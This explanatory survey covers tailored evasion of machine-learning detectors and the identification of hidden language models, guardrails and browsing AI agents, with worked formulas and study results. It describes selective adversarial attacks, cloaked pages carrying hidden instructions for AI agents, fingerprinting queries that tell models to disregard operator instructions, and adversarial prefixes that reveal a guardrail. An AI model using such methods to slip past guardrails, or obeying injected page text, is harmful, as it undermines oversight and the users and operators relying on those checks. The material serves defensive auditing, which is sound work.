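# Environment-Aware and Model-Selective Evasion of AI-Based Detection

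## What tailored evasion is

Tailored evasion means shaping a malicious file, image, message or web page so that it gets past one particular automated detector, or past a detector in one particular setting, while other detectors catch it or other viewers see nothing wrong. These detectors rely on machine-learning models trained on large sets of labelled examples to tell malicious inputs from harmless ones. Security firms use them against malware and phishing, and *Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Čypas and Kurasova, 2026) calls machine learning a core component of modern malware detection. Websites use such detectors against forged or abusive images. Companies that run language models often add a guardrail, a separate model that screens the language model's inputs and outputs.

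Tailored evasion belongs to the wider field of adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learned systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the field's terms.

### The parts of a detector

A detector consists of a processing step p, a model m and a threshold η. The processing step converts the raw input x into a form the model can use, for example by shrinking an image to a fixed size, stripping the formatting from an email, or listing the functions that a program imports from Windows. The model then computes a score, m(p(x)). The detector labels x malicious if the score is at least η and harmless otherwise.

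Most research concentrates on the model m, but an attacker can also target other parts of the system. *Fall of Giants* (2021), a study of commercial text-analysis services, describes an attack on the preprocessing and indexing steps, which happen before the text reaches the model.

Suppose a detector receives 10,000 files in a day, of which 100 are malicious, and it flags 90 of the malicious files and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its true-positive rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%, but more than half of its alarms (99 of 189) are false because harmless files are so much more common. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that operators of malware detectors often set the threshold conservatively for this reason. They accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. This also helps the attacker, who only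 has to get a file's score below the threshold η, even if the file still looks somewhat suspicious.

### Evasion, and what the attacker knows

Evasion means altering an input that the detector flags to get a version x′ that does the same harm but whose score m(p(x′)) is below η. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In image research, the alteration is usually a perturbation, a change to the pixel values too small for a person to notice. A malware author must instead make sure the altered program still runs. Dautartas and colleagues take a program's list of imported functions and add a few that are typical of a chosen category of harmless software. This can move the sample from the malware cluster into that category's region.

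The difficulty of tailoring an evasion depends on the attacker's access to the detector. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data, and can calculate which small change to the input lowers the detector's score fastest. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know which features the detector extracts but not the model's parameters. An adaptive attacker also knows what defences are in place and adjusts to them.

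An attacker who cannot access the target model can train or download a substitute, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and send the result to the real system. Success depends on transferability, the degree to which an input built against one model also misleads another, even one with a different architecture and training data. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio et al., 2013) showed early on that this can work for malicious PDF detection. Its attacks evaded common classifiers with high probability, even when the attacker had only a copy learned from a small surrogate dataset.

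How much tailoring matters depends largely on how often attacks transfer from one model to another. Knowing which model a company runs is valuable to an attacker if attacks seldom transfer, but matters little if they transfer freely.

### Two kinds of tailoring, and two moments for it

A model-selective attack misleads one model, or a few, while others handle the same input correctly. An environment-aware attack depends on where the model reads the input, which may be a phone app that compresses pictures, a sandbox (an isolated machine where analysts run suspicious programs and watch them), or an endpoint (a real user's machine).

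An attacker can tailor an input when creating it or when it is viewed or run. In tailoring at creation, everyone receives the same bytes, and the outcome varies because p or m varies. In switching at viewing or running, the input itself varies. A server checks who is requesting a page and selects which version to send, or a program checks the machine it is on and selects which branch of its code to execute. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a website that recognises an AI agent (a language model that browses on someone's behalf) and sends it a page with hidden instructions, while human visitors get the ordinary page. If a server identifies which language model is reading the page, it can also send text written for that model.

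Tailoring at creation leaves different evidence from tailoring at delivery. If the attacker tailored a file when creating it, a defender who has saved the file has the complete attack and can test it against many models and processing steps. If a server chose which version of a web page to deliver, the saved page may be only the harmless version, and the rule that selected it stays on the attacker's server. Malware that switches its behavior at run time falls in between, because the sample contains the hidden branch. An analyst can in principle find that branch by reading the code, even if it never runs in the sandbox.

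### One bad cell in four

Imagine a company that screens uploaded pictures for forged identity documents. It runs Model A in some countries and Model B in others. Pictures arrive either through the website, at full size, or through a phone app that shrinks them first. An attacker has produced a forgery with these results:

| | Website (full size) | Phone app (shrunken) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | flagged | flagged |
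| Model B | flagged | labelled harmless |

An auditor who tests Model B through the website sees the detector work correctly. A more careful auditor might test Model A through the website, then Model B through the website, then Model A through the other route. These three tests cover both models and both routes, and the detector is right each time. It fails only on Model B through the other route, so only the fourth test finds the failure. Pooling the results does not help much either. If the auditor sends 100 such forgeries through all four combinations, the overall true-positive rate is 75%, which looks like a mediocre detector rather than one that always fails in one combination.

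Switching makes the table even more misleading. Suppose a web page turns malicious only for Model B on a phone, and the detector misses it there. All four cells now read "labelled harmless", and three of those labels are correct. Because the labels are identical, the auditor has to compare the content each cell received to find the evasion.

An attack can be tailored to one camera's image processor, the component that turns raw sensor readings into a colour picture, and have little effect on others. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) kept the classifier's design fixed and varied only the processor. They added perturbations to the raw readings, using a method that rewards fooling one processor and penalises any effect on the others. Across four processors, the attack succeeded on 92.2 to 98.2% of images for the intended one and changed the label on at most 4.8%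 for any other. Confidence scores would have given an auditor little more to go on, since they shifted by over 0.15 for at most 7.1% of images on the wrong processor. Perturbing raw readings requires access to the camera's internals, but the researchers also displayed altered pictures on a monitor and photographed them through two different lenses. This attack succeeded about 90% of the time on the intended lens and under 10% on the other. The experiments used pictures of everyday objects and did not measure how often criminals try such attacks.

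The figures for the table's other axis come from guardrails. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered harmless pictures so that models that screen images and text together would reject them. This produces false alarms, the reverse of evasion. The attack succeeded 75.6 to 85.9% of the time on the model it was built against and 0.7 to 3.7% of the time on the other three. They attribute the gap to differences between the models' image encoders. That explanation should also apply to missed detections, but they did not test any.

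In that study, the attacks were selective simply because they transferred poorly. Phan and colleagues needed the penalty to make theirs selective. Without it, their attacks fooled the other processors between 14.5 and 94.3% of the time, depending on the pair. So a defender cannot assume that an attack on one configuration will or won't work on similar ones.

Both experiments gave the attacker generous access, but a study of a commercial phishing detector found attackers using simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers in that study examined 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Switching also needs no machine learning, only a rule for what to show to whom, which is one reason to take it at least as seriously as more sophisticated perturbations.

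### What tailored evasion is not

Tailored evasion contrasts with a universal attack, which usually means a single perturbation that works on most inputs. Vassilev and colleagues note that such perturbations also tend to transfer between network architectures. An attack that works in every cell of the table is dangerous, but any competent test will reveal it. An attack can still be both universal and tailored, because a perturbation may work on nearly every picture but fool only one model.

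Ordinary distribution shift can happen without an attacker targeting the detector. As software changes, malware changes with it, and a model trained on last year's samples loses accuracy. Researchers call this concept drift, and some operators run a second model to detect it. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks on the two models in combination and finds that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors.

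Drift can also look like tailoring. If Model B is older than Model A, or was trained only on sandbox recordings, it will do worse in some cells even when no one has tailored the input. Ordinary, unaltered malicious files can serve as controls. If they show the same gap between cells, drift is the more likely cause.

Backdoors resemble tailored evasion more closely, since they too have no effect until a condition is met, but that condition is built into the model. An attacker who can tamper with the training data teaches the model to react to a particular pattern, then adds that pattern to the inputs they want to get past it. Tailored evasion instead exploits what the model learned from untampered data. Retraining on clean data should therefore remove a backdoor, but may leave an evasion attack working much as before.

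### Where the idea comes from

The oldest form of tailored evasion is cloaking, which means serving different web content to different kinds of visitor. Site owners used it to manipulate search rankings. Their servers recognised a search engine's crawler and gave it a page written to rank well, while people got something else. Phishing sites adapted cloaking to show security scanners a harmless page. Zychlinski describes a cloaking attack in which the victim is the automated visitor, an AI agent.

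Malware authors developed switching differently. According to *Evasive Intelligence* (2026), they first worked on evading static detectors, which inspect a file without running it. When defenders began running suspicious programs in sandboxes, malware authors added checks for signs of analysis. A program that finds such signs may crash, stall or imitate harmless software, but it carries out its attack on a victim's machine. These checks can be a sign of malware, but they don't prove that a program is malicious. *An In-kernel Forensics Engine for Investigating Evasive Attacks* (2025) cites research that found the same techniques in legitimate software, though less often.

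Selecting by model is the most recent of the three, and it began with a military scenario. *Friend-Safe Adversarial Examples in an Evasion Attack on a Deep Neural Network* (Kwon, Yoon and Choi, 2017) describes a search for inputs that an enemy's classifier would misread and a friendly one would read correctly. A longer version, *Friend-safe evasion attack* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2018), reports complete success on both counts with two standard sets of small images, handwritten digits and everyday objects. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (Khan, Yi and colleagues, 2020) then showed that the two classifiers can be almost the same. Its attacks selectively fooled members of a group of five digit classifiers that shared an architecture, training method and training data, and differed only in their random starting values. These were white-box attacks on a very easy task, but the result casts doubt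 on the assumption that two separately trained copies of a product will fail on the same inputs.

### The order of a defender's work

Much academic work on evasion assumes an attacker with direct, unrestricted access to the model. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that in a real system such access would point to a larger security failure, and that researchers have been defending the model when they should defend the system. Someone who runs a detector does better to start by asking what an outsider can learn, by sending queries or just watching, about which model is running and in what setting. The paper adds that an attacker's reconnaissance looks anomalous compared with normal use, so the same review may also reveal ways to detect it.

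The next step is to measure how much knowing the model's identity helps an attacker. If attacks built on a freely available substitute succeed nearly as often as attacks built on the real model, hiding the model's identity adds little protection, and the effort would be better directed at other defenses.

The third step is to test each environment in the combinations that users actually encounter, for the reason given in the fourth cell of the table. Defences are chosen only after this step because the remedies differ so much. Concealing the model does not stop a program that checks for a sandbox, and even a perfectly disguised sandbox is no help against a picture that looks harmless only after a phone has shrunk it.

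## Testing whether a hidden model or filter can be identified from its answers

Many companies do not disclose which model their service runs, but outsiders may be able to identify it from its answers. Researchers call this model fingerprinting, which is active if the outsider chooses the queries and passive if the outsider only observes.

An operator can measure the risk by trying to identify the model behind their own service as an outsider would. They list the models an outsider would consider, run each under many settings, and train a classifier to identify each model from its answers. They then test the classifier on deployments with settings absent from the training data, and on models that were not on the list. Skipping this test can easily give a misleading result, because the classifier may have learned to recognise a particular set of instructions rather than the model.

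### What an image classifier's answers give away

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of this test on classifiers that read handwritten digits. The researchers tried to infer a classifier's design rather than its name. They trained 10,000 classifiers, dropped those with an accuracy below 98% and combined some of the rest into ensembles, for a total of 11,282. These differed in 12 attributes, including the number of layers, the training algorithm and the share of the data used for training.

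The researchers then trained a metamodel, a classifier that takes other classifiers' answers as its input. They sent the same 100 images to each of 5,000 classifiers. A classifier returned ten scores per image, one for each digit, and so produced a list of 1,000 numbers. From that list the metamodel learned to predict all 12 attributes at once. In symbols, training looked for the parameters θ that minimise

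average over f of Σₐ L( mₐ([f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)]; θ), yₐ )

where f is a training classifier, x₁ to xₙ are the images, yₐ is the true value of attribute a, mₐ is the metamodel's prediction of it, and L is a penalty for wrong predictions. The test used 1,000 other classifiers.

Accuracy depended heavily on how much of each answer the metamodel received. The right-hand column below rescales the results so that guessing scores 0% and perfect prediction scores 100%.

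| Output for each of the 100 images | Average accuracy over 12 attributes | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| A score for every digit | 73.4% | 59% |
| All digits, ranked by likelihood | 69.7% | 53% |
| The least likely digit only | 54.4% | 30% |
| The most likely digit only | 39.5% | 7% |
| Guessing | 34.9% | 0% |

Returning only the top label hid nearly everything that could identify the model, whereas replacing scores with a ranking hid very little. Good classifiers almost always agree on which digit an image shows, so their top labels are mostly the same. Their second-ranked labels differ, and the metamodel's accuracy rose sharply once its input included them.

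When a detector only distinguishes malicious from harmless inputs, its second choice adds no information, so its operator has to choose between returning the score and returning only the verdict. These results favour returning only the verdict. But the benefit may be smaller than the table suggests, because detectors for malware or forged pictures probably disagree with each other more often than digit classifiers do, and each disagreement helps an outsider tell them apart.

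Withholding scores is also much less effective against someone who designs their queries. Oh and colleagues optimised images so that a classifier's answer would reveal one of its own attributes. For example, they designed one image so that classifiers with max pooling (a step that condenses the image inside the network) would label it "1" and those without it would label it "0". That image gave the right answer about 94.8% of the time. Using only the top label, one such image per attribute gave an average accuracy of 52.7%, compared with 39.5% for 100 ordinary images. The designed images look nothing like digits, so an operator who inspects incoming queries might notice them.

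An imperfect candidate list can still be useful to an outsider. When the researchers trained the metamodel on networks with two or three layers of each type and tested it on networks with four, it kept 77 to 81% of its advantage over guessing. In the hardest case, a mismatch in training algorithm and batch size, it kept 64 to 70%.

The method also worked on 19 publicly available photo classifiers from five design families, not just on small, simple digit classifiers. With 100 queries, the metamodel identified the right family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Oh and colleagues found that knowing the family made their attacks somewhat more effective.

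### Identifying a language model with eight queries

Language models are harder to identify because the same model can answer the same question in many ways. Its word choice is partly random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Operators also add a system prompt (instructions the user does not see), and some add retrieved documents or directions to reason step by step. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents an active fingerprinting tool that works despite much of this variation.

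The first step was to choose the queries. A useful query gets different answers from different models but consistent answers from the same model under different settings. If d measures the distance between two answers, v and v′ are two models, and s and s′ are two settings, then a useful query q has a large average d(v(q), v′(q)) and a small average d(s(v(q)), s′(v(q))).

The researchers started with about 50 candidate queries, some of which asked about the model's own identity or training. Others were requests that safety-trained models decline, which help identify a model because each one words its refusals differently. The candidates also included questions on sensitive topics where safety training leads to a predictable position, and malformed inputs such as a sentence that mixes languages. The researchers combined some queries with text telling the model to disregard its operator's instructions,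 which made the answers more consistent across settings. They then selected eight queries one at a time, each time adding the one that raised accuracy most.

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Many models give the name of a different company's model, probably because their training data included that model's output. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt. But a wrong answer still helps identify a model if that model gives it consistently and others do not.

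Next, an embedding model (a network that represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers) converts each query and its answer into numbers. A small network then combines the eight pairs into a single list of 384 numbers, which serves as the deployment's signature.

LLMmap can match this signature in two ways. The closed-set version assumes every possible model is known, and its final layer classifies the signature as one of 42 model versions. In the open-set version, training brings signatures from the same model close together and pushes those from different models apart. LLMmap then finds the nearest signature in a database. Anyone can add a new model by recording its signature, without retraining the network.

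The researchers divided 60 system prompts, the ranges of the sampling settings, and the templates for retrieval and step-by-step reasoning into two halves, one for training and one for testing. The classifier therefore could not succeed by recognising a familiar prompt.

The closed-set version was right 95.3% of the time with eight queries and about 90% with three. The open-set version reached 91%. When the researchers left a model out of training and only added its signature to the database, accuracy on that model averaged 81%. The closed-set version did worst on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mostly because it confused the model with a version that another company had fine-tuned (trained further). This mistake may not matter to an attacker if attacks transfer between the two.

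### Can an operator block the queries?

Pasquini and colleagues also tested a defence designed with knowledge of the kinds of query to expect. It replaced any answer that mentioned a model or company name, or that contained typical refusal phrases, with either a fixed sentence or an answer from another, randomly chosen model. Both replacements cut the tool's accuracy by more than half. The random model's answers worked better because they misled the classifier.

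However, an adaptive attacker could switch to other kinds of query and do about as well as before. Ordinary requests also worked, though it took more of them. When Pasquini and colleagues drew 30 everyday tasks at random from a public collection of instructions and retrained the classifier on the answers, it still reached about 90%. An operator cannot refuse such requests without refusing ordinary customers. The researchers conclude that completely hiding a model's identity while keeping the model useful is probably not feasible.

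LLMmap did less well in later tests. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested it on 12 newer models behind 18 system prompts, many of them detailed instructions for services such as coding help or medical advice. It identified the right model 36.6% of the time when the reference answers came from one general-purpose prompt, and 57.4% when they came from the other prompts in the test. Common filters also interfered with its queries. One filter for manipulative prompts flagged three of its eight queries, another flagged four, and a filter for off-topic questions rejected 133 of 144 attempts.

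The same researchers' method got past those obstacles. It starts by asking the service a harmless question about the service's own subject, and uses the answer as the basis for three comparisons. Each candidate model answers the same question, continues the service's answer from partway through, and replies to a follow-up question with the earlier exchange in view. The hidden system prompt shaped the service's answer, so giving that answer to the candidates reproduces part of the prompt's influence without requiring anyone to know its text. The method then scores each candidate on how closely its text matches the service's in meaning and wording.

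Li and colleagues identified the right model among 27 candidates 80.6% of the time with three starting questions, at a cost of about four cents per model. The off-topic filter rejected only three of their 54 starting questions. An operator who sees a filter block the published LLMmap queries, and tests nothing else, would therefore badly underestimate how exposed the service is.

### Checking for one model, and identifying models by watching

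A narrower test checks whether a service runs one particular model. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) does this by asking for a random number and adding a string of seemingly meaningless text, optimised so that the model in question replies with a number chosen in advance. Other models reply with a different number, though a model that picks a three-digit number truly at random will match once in a thousand tries.

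A single query identified the target model over 95% of the time, with a false-positive rate under 0.2%. The optimised text is essential because, without it, several models gave the same supposedly random digits every time, and one gave different digits whenever the system prompt changed.

LLMmap chooses among many models and needs only their answers, so it also works on private models. TRAP tests whether the hidden model is one particular model, and building its query requires a copy of that model's parameters. Anyone can therefore use TRAP to look for an openly available model, but only the developer, or someone who has stolen the model, can use it to look for a private one. TRAP's strings also look strange to anyone who reads the logs.

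Passive fingerprinting leaves nothing strange in the logs at all. Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025), in *Invisible Traces*, trained a text classifier on models' answers to general prompts and combined it with LLMmap. Each method gives every candidate model a probability, and the hybrid takes a weighted average:

P(model) = α · P_active(model) + (1 − α) · P_passive(model)

Suppose the active method gives Model A a probability of 0.5 and Model B 0.4, while the passive method gives them 0.2 and 0.7. With α = 0.5, the averages are 0.35 for A and 0.55 for B, so the combined result favors B even though the active method alone favors A.

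In their tests with ten samples, LLMmap alone reached 74.4%, the passive classifier 79.4% and the combination 86.5%. Their third method, in which one language model questioned the service and another judged the replies, reached only 31.6% and added nothing to the combination. The passive classifier's result matters most to an operator because it suggests that blocking suspicious queries would leave much of the risk in place. An AI agent's browsing behaviour may also indicate its model.

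### Tracing scam chatbots

Defenders can use the same techniques against attackers. An investigator talking to a scam chatbot wants to know which model it uses and whether the same group runs other scams. Unusual queries could alert a human supervising the bot, so *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) relies on ordinary conversation.

A "detective" model held about 240,000 conversations with chatbots built from six base models and 40 system prompts. Using message lengths and counts of words, character sequences and punctuation, a simple classifier identified the right base model 98% of the time after a few turns. It told two sizes of the same OpenAI model apart 95% of the time.

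That figure comes from ordinary cross-validation on chatbots the researchers built themselves. This method divides the conversations into parts and tests on each in turn, so the same system prompts may have appeared in both training and testing. LLMmap's evaluation ruled out this overlap. The researchers could not check which base models real scam bots use because nobody outside the scams knows.

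The researchers trained a second model on pairs of conversations to check whether both came from the same source, and tested it on system prompts that were absent from its training. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per chatbot combined.

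The field test used conversations between suspected scammers and a simulated victim on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. The researchers compared 471 pairs from the same scam account with 471 pairs from different accounts. The AUC was 0.96 at first, but fell to 0.81 after the researchers removed repeats of scripted messages sent by the same account.

An investigator could use a result like this to decide which cases to examine together, but it is far too weak to prove a link. In the laboratory test with a single pair, the threshold that wrongly linked 9.5% of unrelated chatbots identified only 36.7% of the real matches. With 50 conversations, the test identified 76.1% of the matches and wrongly linked 7.3% of unrelated chatbots, but few investigators will have 50 conversations with one scammer.

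### Guardrails that return only a refusal

Guardrails reveal much less to outsiders. A guardrail labels a text safe or unsafe, and the user sees only whether the service refused. A refusal may also come from a different guardrail or from the language model itself. To address this, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, propose AP-Test, a method that constructs harmless texts that one particular guardrail wrongly flags and other guardrails accept. If a service refuses most of these texts, it probably uses that guardrail.

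Each text consists of an ordinary question and a prefix of 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A search program repeatedly swaps tokens in the prefix to minimise

L = L₁ + α·L₂ + β·L₃

L₁ is small when the candidate guardrail labels the text unsafe. L₂ falls as the guardrail moves away from the label "safe", so minimizing it has a similar effect. L₃ is small when a separate safety scorer rates the text as harmless. The experiments used a hate-speech detector as this scorer, to stand in for all the other guardrails and the language model's own safety training. The weights were α = 0.01 and β = 1,000.

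Leaving out parts of the formula shows what each contributes. In a test built to find the guardrail LlamaGuard3, adding L₂ raised the refusal rate of a service using LlamaGuard3 from 72% to 84%. L₃ matters more, because without it a service using a different guardrail, WildGuard, refused 86% of the texts, nearly as many as LlamaGuard3 flagged. The ordinary question is just as important. When the researchers optimised prefixes without one, a service using the original LlamaGuard refused more of the texts than a service using LlamaGuard3.

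The tester checks for an input guardrail by sending the texts. To check for an output guardrail, the tester asks the language model to repeat each text, so that the guardrail processes it as part of the reply.

The tester then needs a rule for deciding how many refusals are enough. Let r_t be the share of the texts that the candidate guardrail flags when the tester runs it directly, and r the share that the service refuses. The match score is

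MS = (min(r, r_t) / r_t)^λ

and the tester concludes that the guardrail is present if the score is above 0.5. The experiments used λ = 2. Suppose the guardrail flags 90% of the texts. If the service refuses 70%, the score is (0.7 / 0.9)² = 0.60, so the guardrail counts as present. If the service refuses 60%, the score is (0.6 / 0.9)² = 0.44, and it counts as absent. The dividing line is a refusal rate of about 64%. With 50 texts, 32 refusals would mean "present" and 31 would mean "absent", so a tester with a result near the line should generate more texts before drawing a conclusion.

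The formula ignores refusals beyond r_t, so a service that refuses everything gets a perfect score of 1 for every candidate. A filter that rejects any garbled text would have the same effect. As controls, a tester can send the same questions once without the prefixes and once with equally garbled prefixes that the candidate guardrail accepts. If the service refuses the second set too, its refusals are weak evidence of which guardrail it runs.

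Yang and colleagues used AP-Test to try to detect four candidate guardrails, WildGuard and three generations of LlamaGuard. They built 11 test services on each of two language models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. In each set, one service had no guardrail and the others each had a different one. AP-Test was right every time, on both the input and output sides. It was also right about all 36 services in another experiment that combined input and output guardrails.

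The margins varied. In the input test for WildGuard, the service that used it scored 1.00 and no other service scored above 0.05. The output test gave less clear results because language models don't always repeat a text exactly. In the test for LlamaGuard2, a service that used LlamaGuard3 scored 0.44, which is close to a false identification.

Fine-tuning a public guardrail may not disguise it. Two guardrails in the Aegis series, both fine-tuned from LlamaGuard, scored 1.00 and 0.81 in the LlamaGuard input test. The researchers count derivatives like these as correct matches.

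The perfect results apply only to guardrails that the tester can download and to their close derivatives. The search uses the candidate's internal calculations to choose which tokens to swap, so it cannot identify a company's private guardrail unless that guardrail is derived from a public one. Outsiders who cannot identify a private guardrail this way may still be able to evade it. The study also did not cover filters based on fixed rules.

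### How identification tests mislead

The most common problem is that the service runs a model missing from the list of candidates. A closed-set classifier will still name one of the models on its list. Pasquini and colleagues trained an additional classifier to recognise unlisted models from the pattern of distances to all the stored signatures, and it was right 82.3% of the time in a test where half the cases were unlisted. In practice, most services probably run well-known models. If 10 services in 100 ran an unlisted model, and the classifier were equally accurate on listed and unlisted models, it would flag about 8 of those 10 but also about 16 of the other 90, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be false.

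Li and colleagues use a simpler rule, accepting the best match only if its score exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin. A larger margin rejects more unlisted models but also discards more correct answers. The rule is likely to work poorly when the list contains two closely related models, since both will get similarly high scores.

A modified version of a listed model falls somewhere between listed and unlisted. Pasquini and colleagues compared five fine-tuned versions of one Llama model with the original. A version with its safety training removed stayed closest to the original's signature, because most of its answers had not changed. A version trained on medical data moved furthest away, and had begun to identify itself as an OpenAI model. *SetPrint* (2026), a study of tracing modified models to their source, describes identifying a model's origin from its text alone as still challenging.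 An auditor should therefore include popular fine-tuned versions in the candidate list and treat a match as stronger evidence of a model's family than of its exact version.

A provider may also update a model without notice after the tester has collected reference answers, and the service may then no longer match them. A reseller can advertise one model and run another. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites audits that found many commercial services departing from the developer's original model. It proposes a check that needs only short prompts and one-word replies, comparing how often the service gives each possible reply with how often the advertised model does.

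Across 165 models, the check had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors. An operator who ran it daily at that threshold would get about 27 false alarms a year, so a single failure should lead to a repeat test rather than an accusation. A similar method, model equality testing, tests whether two services' answers follow the same statistical distribution. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026), which surveys such methods, notes that model equality testing compares a service with a reference model by sending both the same requests. Either check works better if the tester collects the reference answers on the same day as the service's answers.

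Identification is hardest when a service runs several models. Bhardwaj and Mishra describe customer-support systems that send easy questions to a small model and difficult ones to a larger one. Others have a second model edit the first one's answer, which can remove the habits of style that a classifier relies on. If five of LLMmap's eight answers come from one model and three from another, the combined signature may match neither, or may match a third model that the service doesn't use.

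Li and colleagues reduce this problem by asking only two questions in a row on the same topic, which a router is likely to send to the same model. An auditor can also group the answers by difficulty, topic and region, and try to identify the model behind each group. An auditor would need to do this for the company in the identity-document example, which runs Model A in some countries and Model B in others. A test from a single country could correctly identify Model A without revealing that Model B exists.

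## Testing whether websites can identify an AI agent and its model

LLMmap and similar tools identify a model from its written answers. A website that an AI agent visits receives only page requests, clicks, scrolls and typed text, not the agent's reasoning or its report to the user. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind automated attacks, calls identifying a model under these conditions blind fingerprinting. The observer can neither choose the model's input nor read its output, and sees only the output's effects.

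A site owner may want to know whether a visitor is automated, which agent product it is, or which model it uses. The owner may have an ordinary reason, such as charging AI companies for access or excluding automated visits from audience figures. An attacker could use the same information to send each agent a page written for its model.

Identifying an agent and identifying its model need separate tests because an agent combines a model with a harness, the software that connects the model to a browser. The harness gives the model a screenshot or text version of the page, then turns the model's reply into clicks and keystrokes. Recognising Claude for Chrome narrows down the model, because the product runs on Anthropic's own models. But the open-source harness Browser Use works with models from several companies, so recognising it leaves the model unknown.

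### What a site can observe

| Signal | Examples | What it mostly reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Declared identity | A name or signature sent with each request | The product, if its maker cooperates |
| Browser attributes | Screen size, fonts, time zone | The computer and browser |
| Network traits | Internet address, connection settings, request headers | The hosting and browser software |
| Actions | Pauses, typing, scrolling, pointer movement | The harness and, within one harness, the model |

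Anyone can fake a name, so some companies have adopted Web Bot Auth, which adds a cryptographic signature to requests. Signing is voluntary, so a missing signature is no evidence that the visitor is a person. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists four agents that do not use it, including OpenAI's Atlas browser and Perplexity's Comet.

Network traits are harder to fake, but they often reflect the user's connection or browser rather than the agent. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents, several simpler bots and some human visitors to their own test sites. Agents running on a user's computer had that user's internet address, so a list of suspicious addresses would not catch them. ChatGPT's agent connected from data centres, but two other companies routed their cloud agents through home connections on more than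 30 networks. The message that opens an encrypted connection also did little to identify agents, because its details depend on the browser. Claude for Chrome produced the same three patterns as a person using the same version of Chrome.

The researchers could still distinguish all six agents from people and from each other by combining network traits, request headers and browser attributes. But the human visits came from only two computers, so the result is weak evidence of how often such a classifier would mistake ordinary visitors for agents.

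### Telling agents from people, and from each other

Wang and colleagues added the agents' actions to the comparison. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Seven agents completed 1,000 sessions each, and 56 students contributed 546 sessions on their own computers. A script in the page recorded 418 features of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest.

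They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of sessions the classifier attributes to an agent that really came from that agent. Recall is the share of the agent's sessions that the classifier finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test contains 75 sessions from Agent A. The classifier attributes 80 sessions to Agent A, 60 of them correctly. Precision is 60/80, or 75%, recall is 60/75, or 80%, and F1 is about 0.77. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the classes, so a rare agent counts as much as a common one.

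Browser attributes alone gave an F1 of 0.82, behaviour alone 0.9994, and the two together 1.0. Most of the errors with browser attributes involved Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, which had identical attributes when they ran on the same Mac. They were easy to tell apart by behaviour because Atlas pasted its text, Browser Use typed with gaps of about five milliseconds between keys, and Claude for Chrome normally filled in a field without any keystrokes. With all seven agents, the pointer jumped straight to each target instead of moving across the page as it does when a person uses it.

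Many of these behaviors come from the harness. Skyvern, for example, inserts all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once and then types the rest. The researchers found this rule in Skyvern's source code, so it should apply whichever model Skyvern runs.

A perfect score on this test is limited evidence of accuracy, partly because only about 109 of the test sessions came from people. Zero errors in 109 sessions is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 2.7%. At that rate, a site with a million human visits a day could wrongly flag 27,000 of them. Each student also contributed about ten sessions, so a random split would put sessions from most students in both the training and test sets.

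The behavioural classifier did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. The combined classifier's F1 stayed higher, at 0.93 to 0.97. However, the agents used the same computers in training and testing, so the combined classifier may have done better partly by recognising the computers.

The researchers also turned on the free bot-blocking tools from Cloudflare, whose services more than a fifth of websites use. The tools fully blocked one of the seven agents, Manus, which appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and probably identified itself. The other six finished their tasks. Fayolle and colleagues found that one of Cloudflare's free tools blocked only traffic from known data centres, which would explain why agents running on a user's own computer got through.

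Wang and colleagues' classifier detected all seven agents, but they had trained it on those agents on the same site. Cloudflare's tools have to work on any site without blocking human visitors. The comparison is good evidence that free tools miss most agents, but it does not show that the classifier would do better than those tools across the web.

Fayolle and colleagues found that stealth modes, which some agents offer to avoid detection, often made them easier to detect. With one agent's stealth mode on, a reputation service listed 98% of the agent's IP addresses as abusive, compared with 2% for its ordinary cloud version. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested five levels of human imitation, one of which used pointer paths generated by a neural network trained on real human movements. Its detector caught all 524 sessions. All the sessions used standard browser-automation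 software, which leaves its own traces, and the study did not cover input generated in other ways.

### How soon a site can recognise the product

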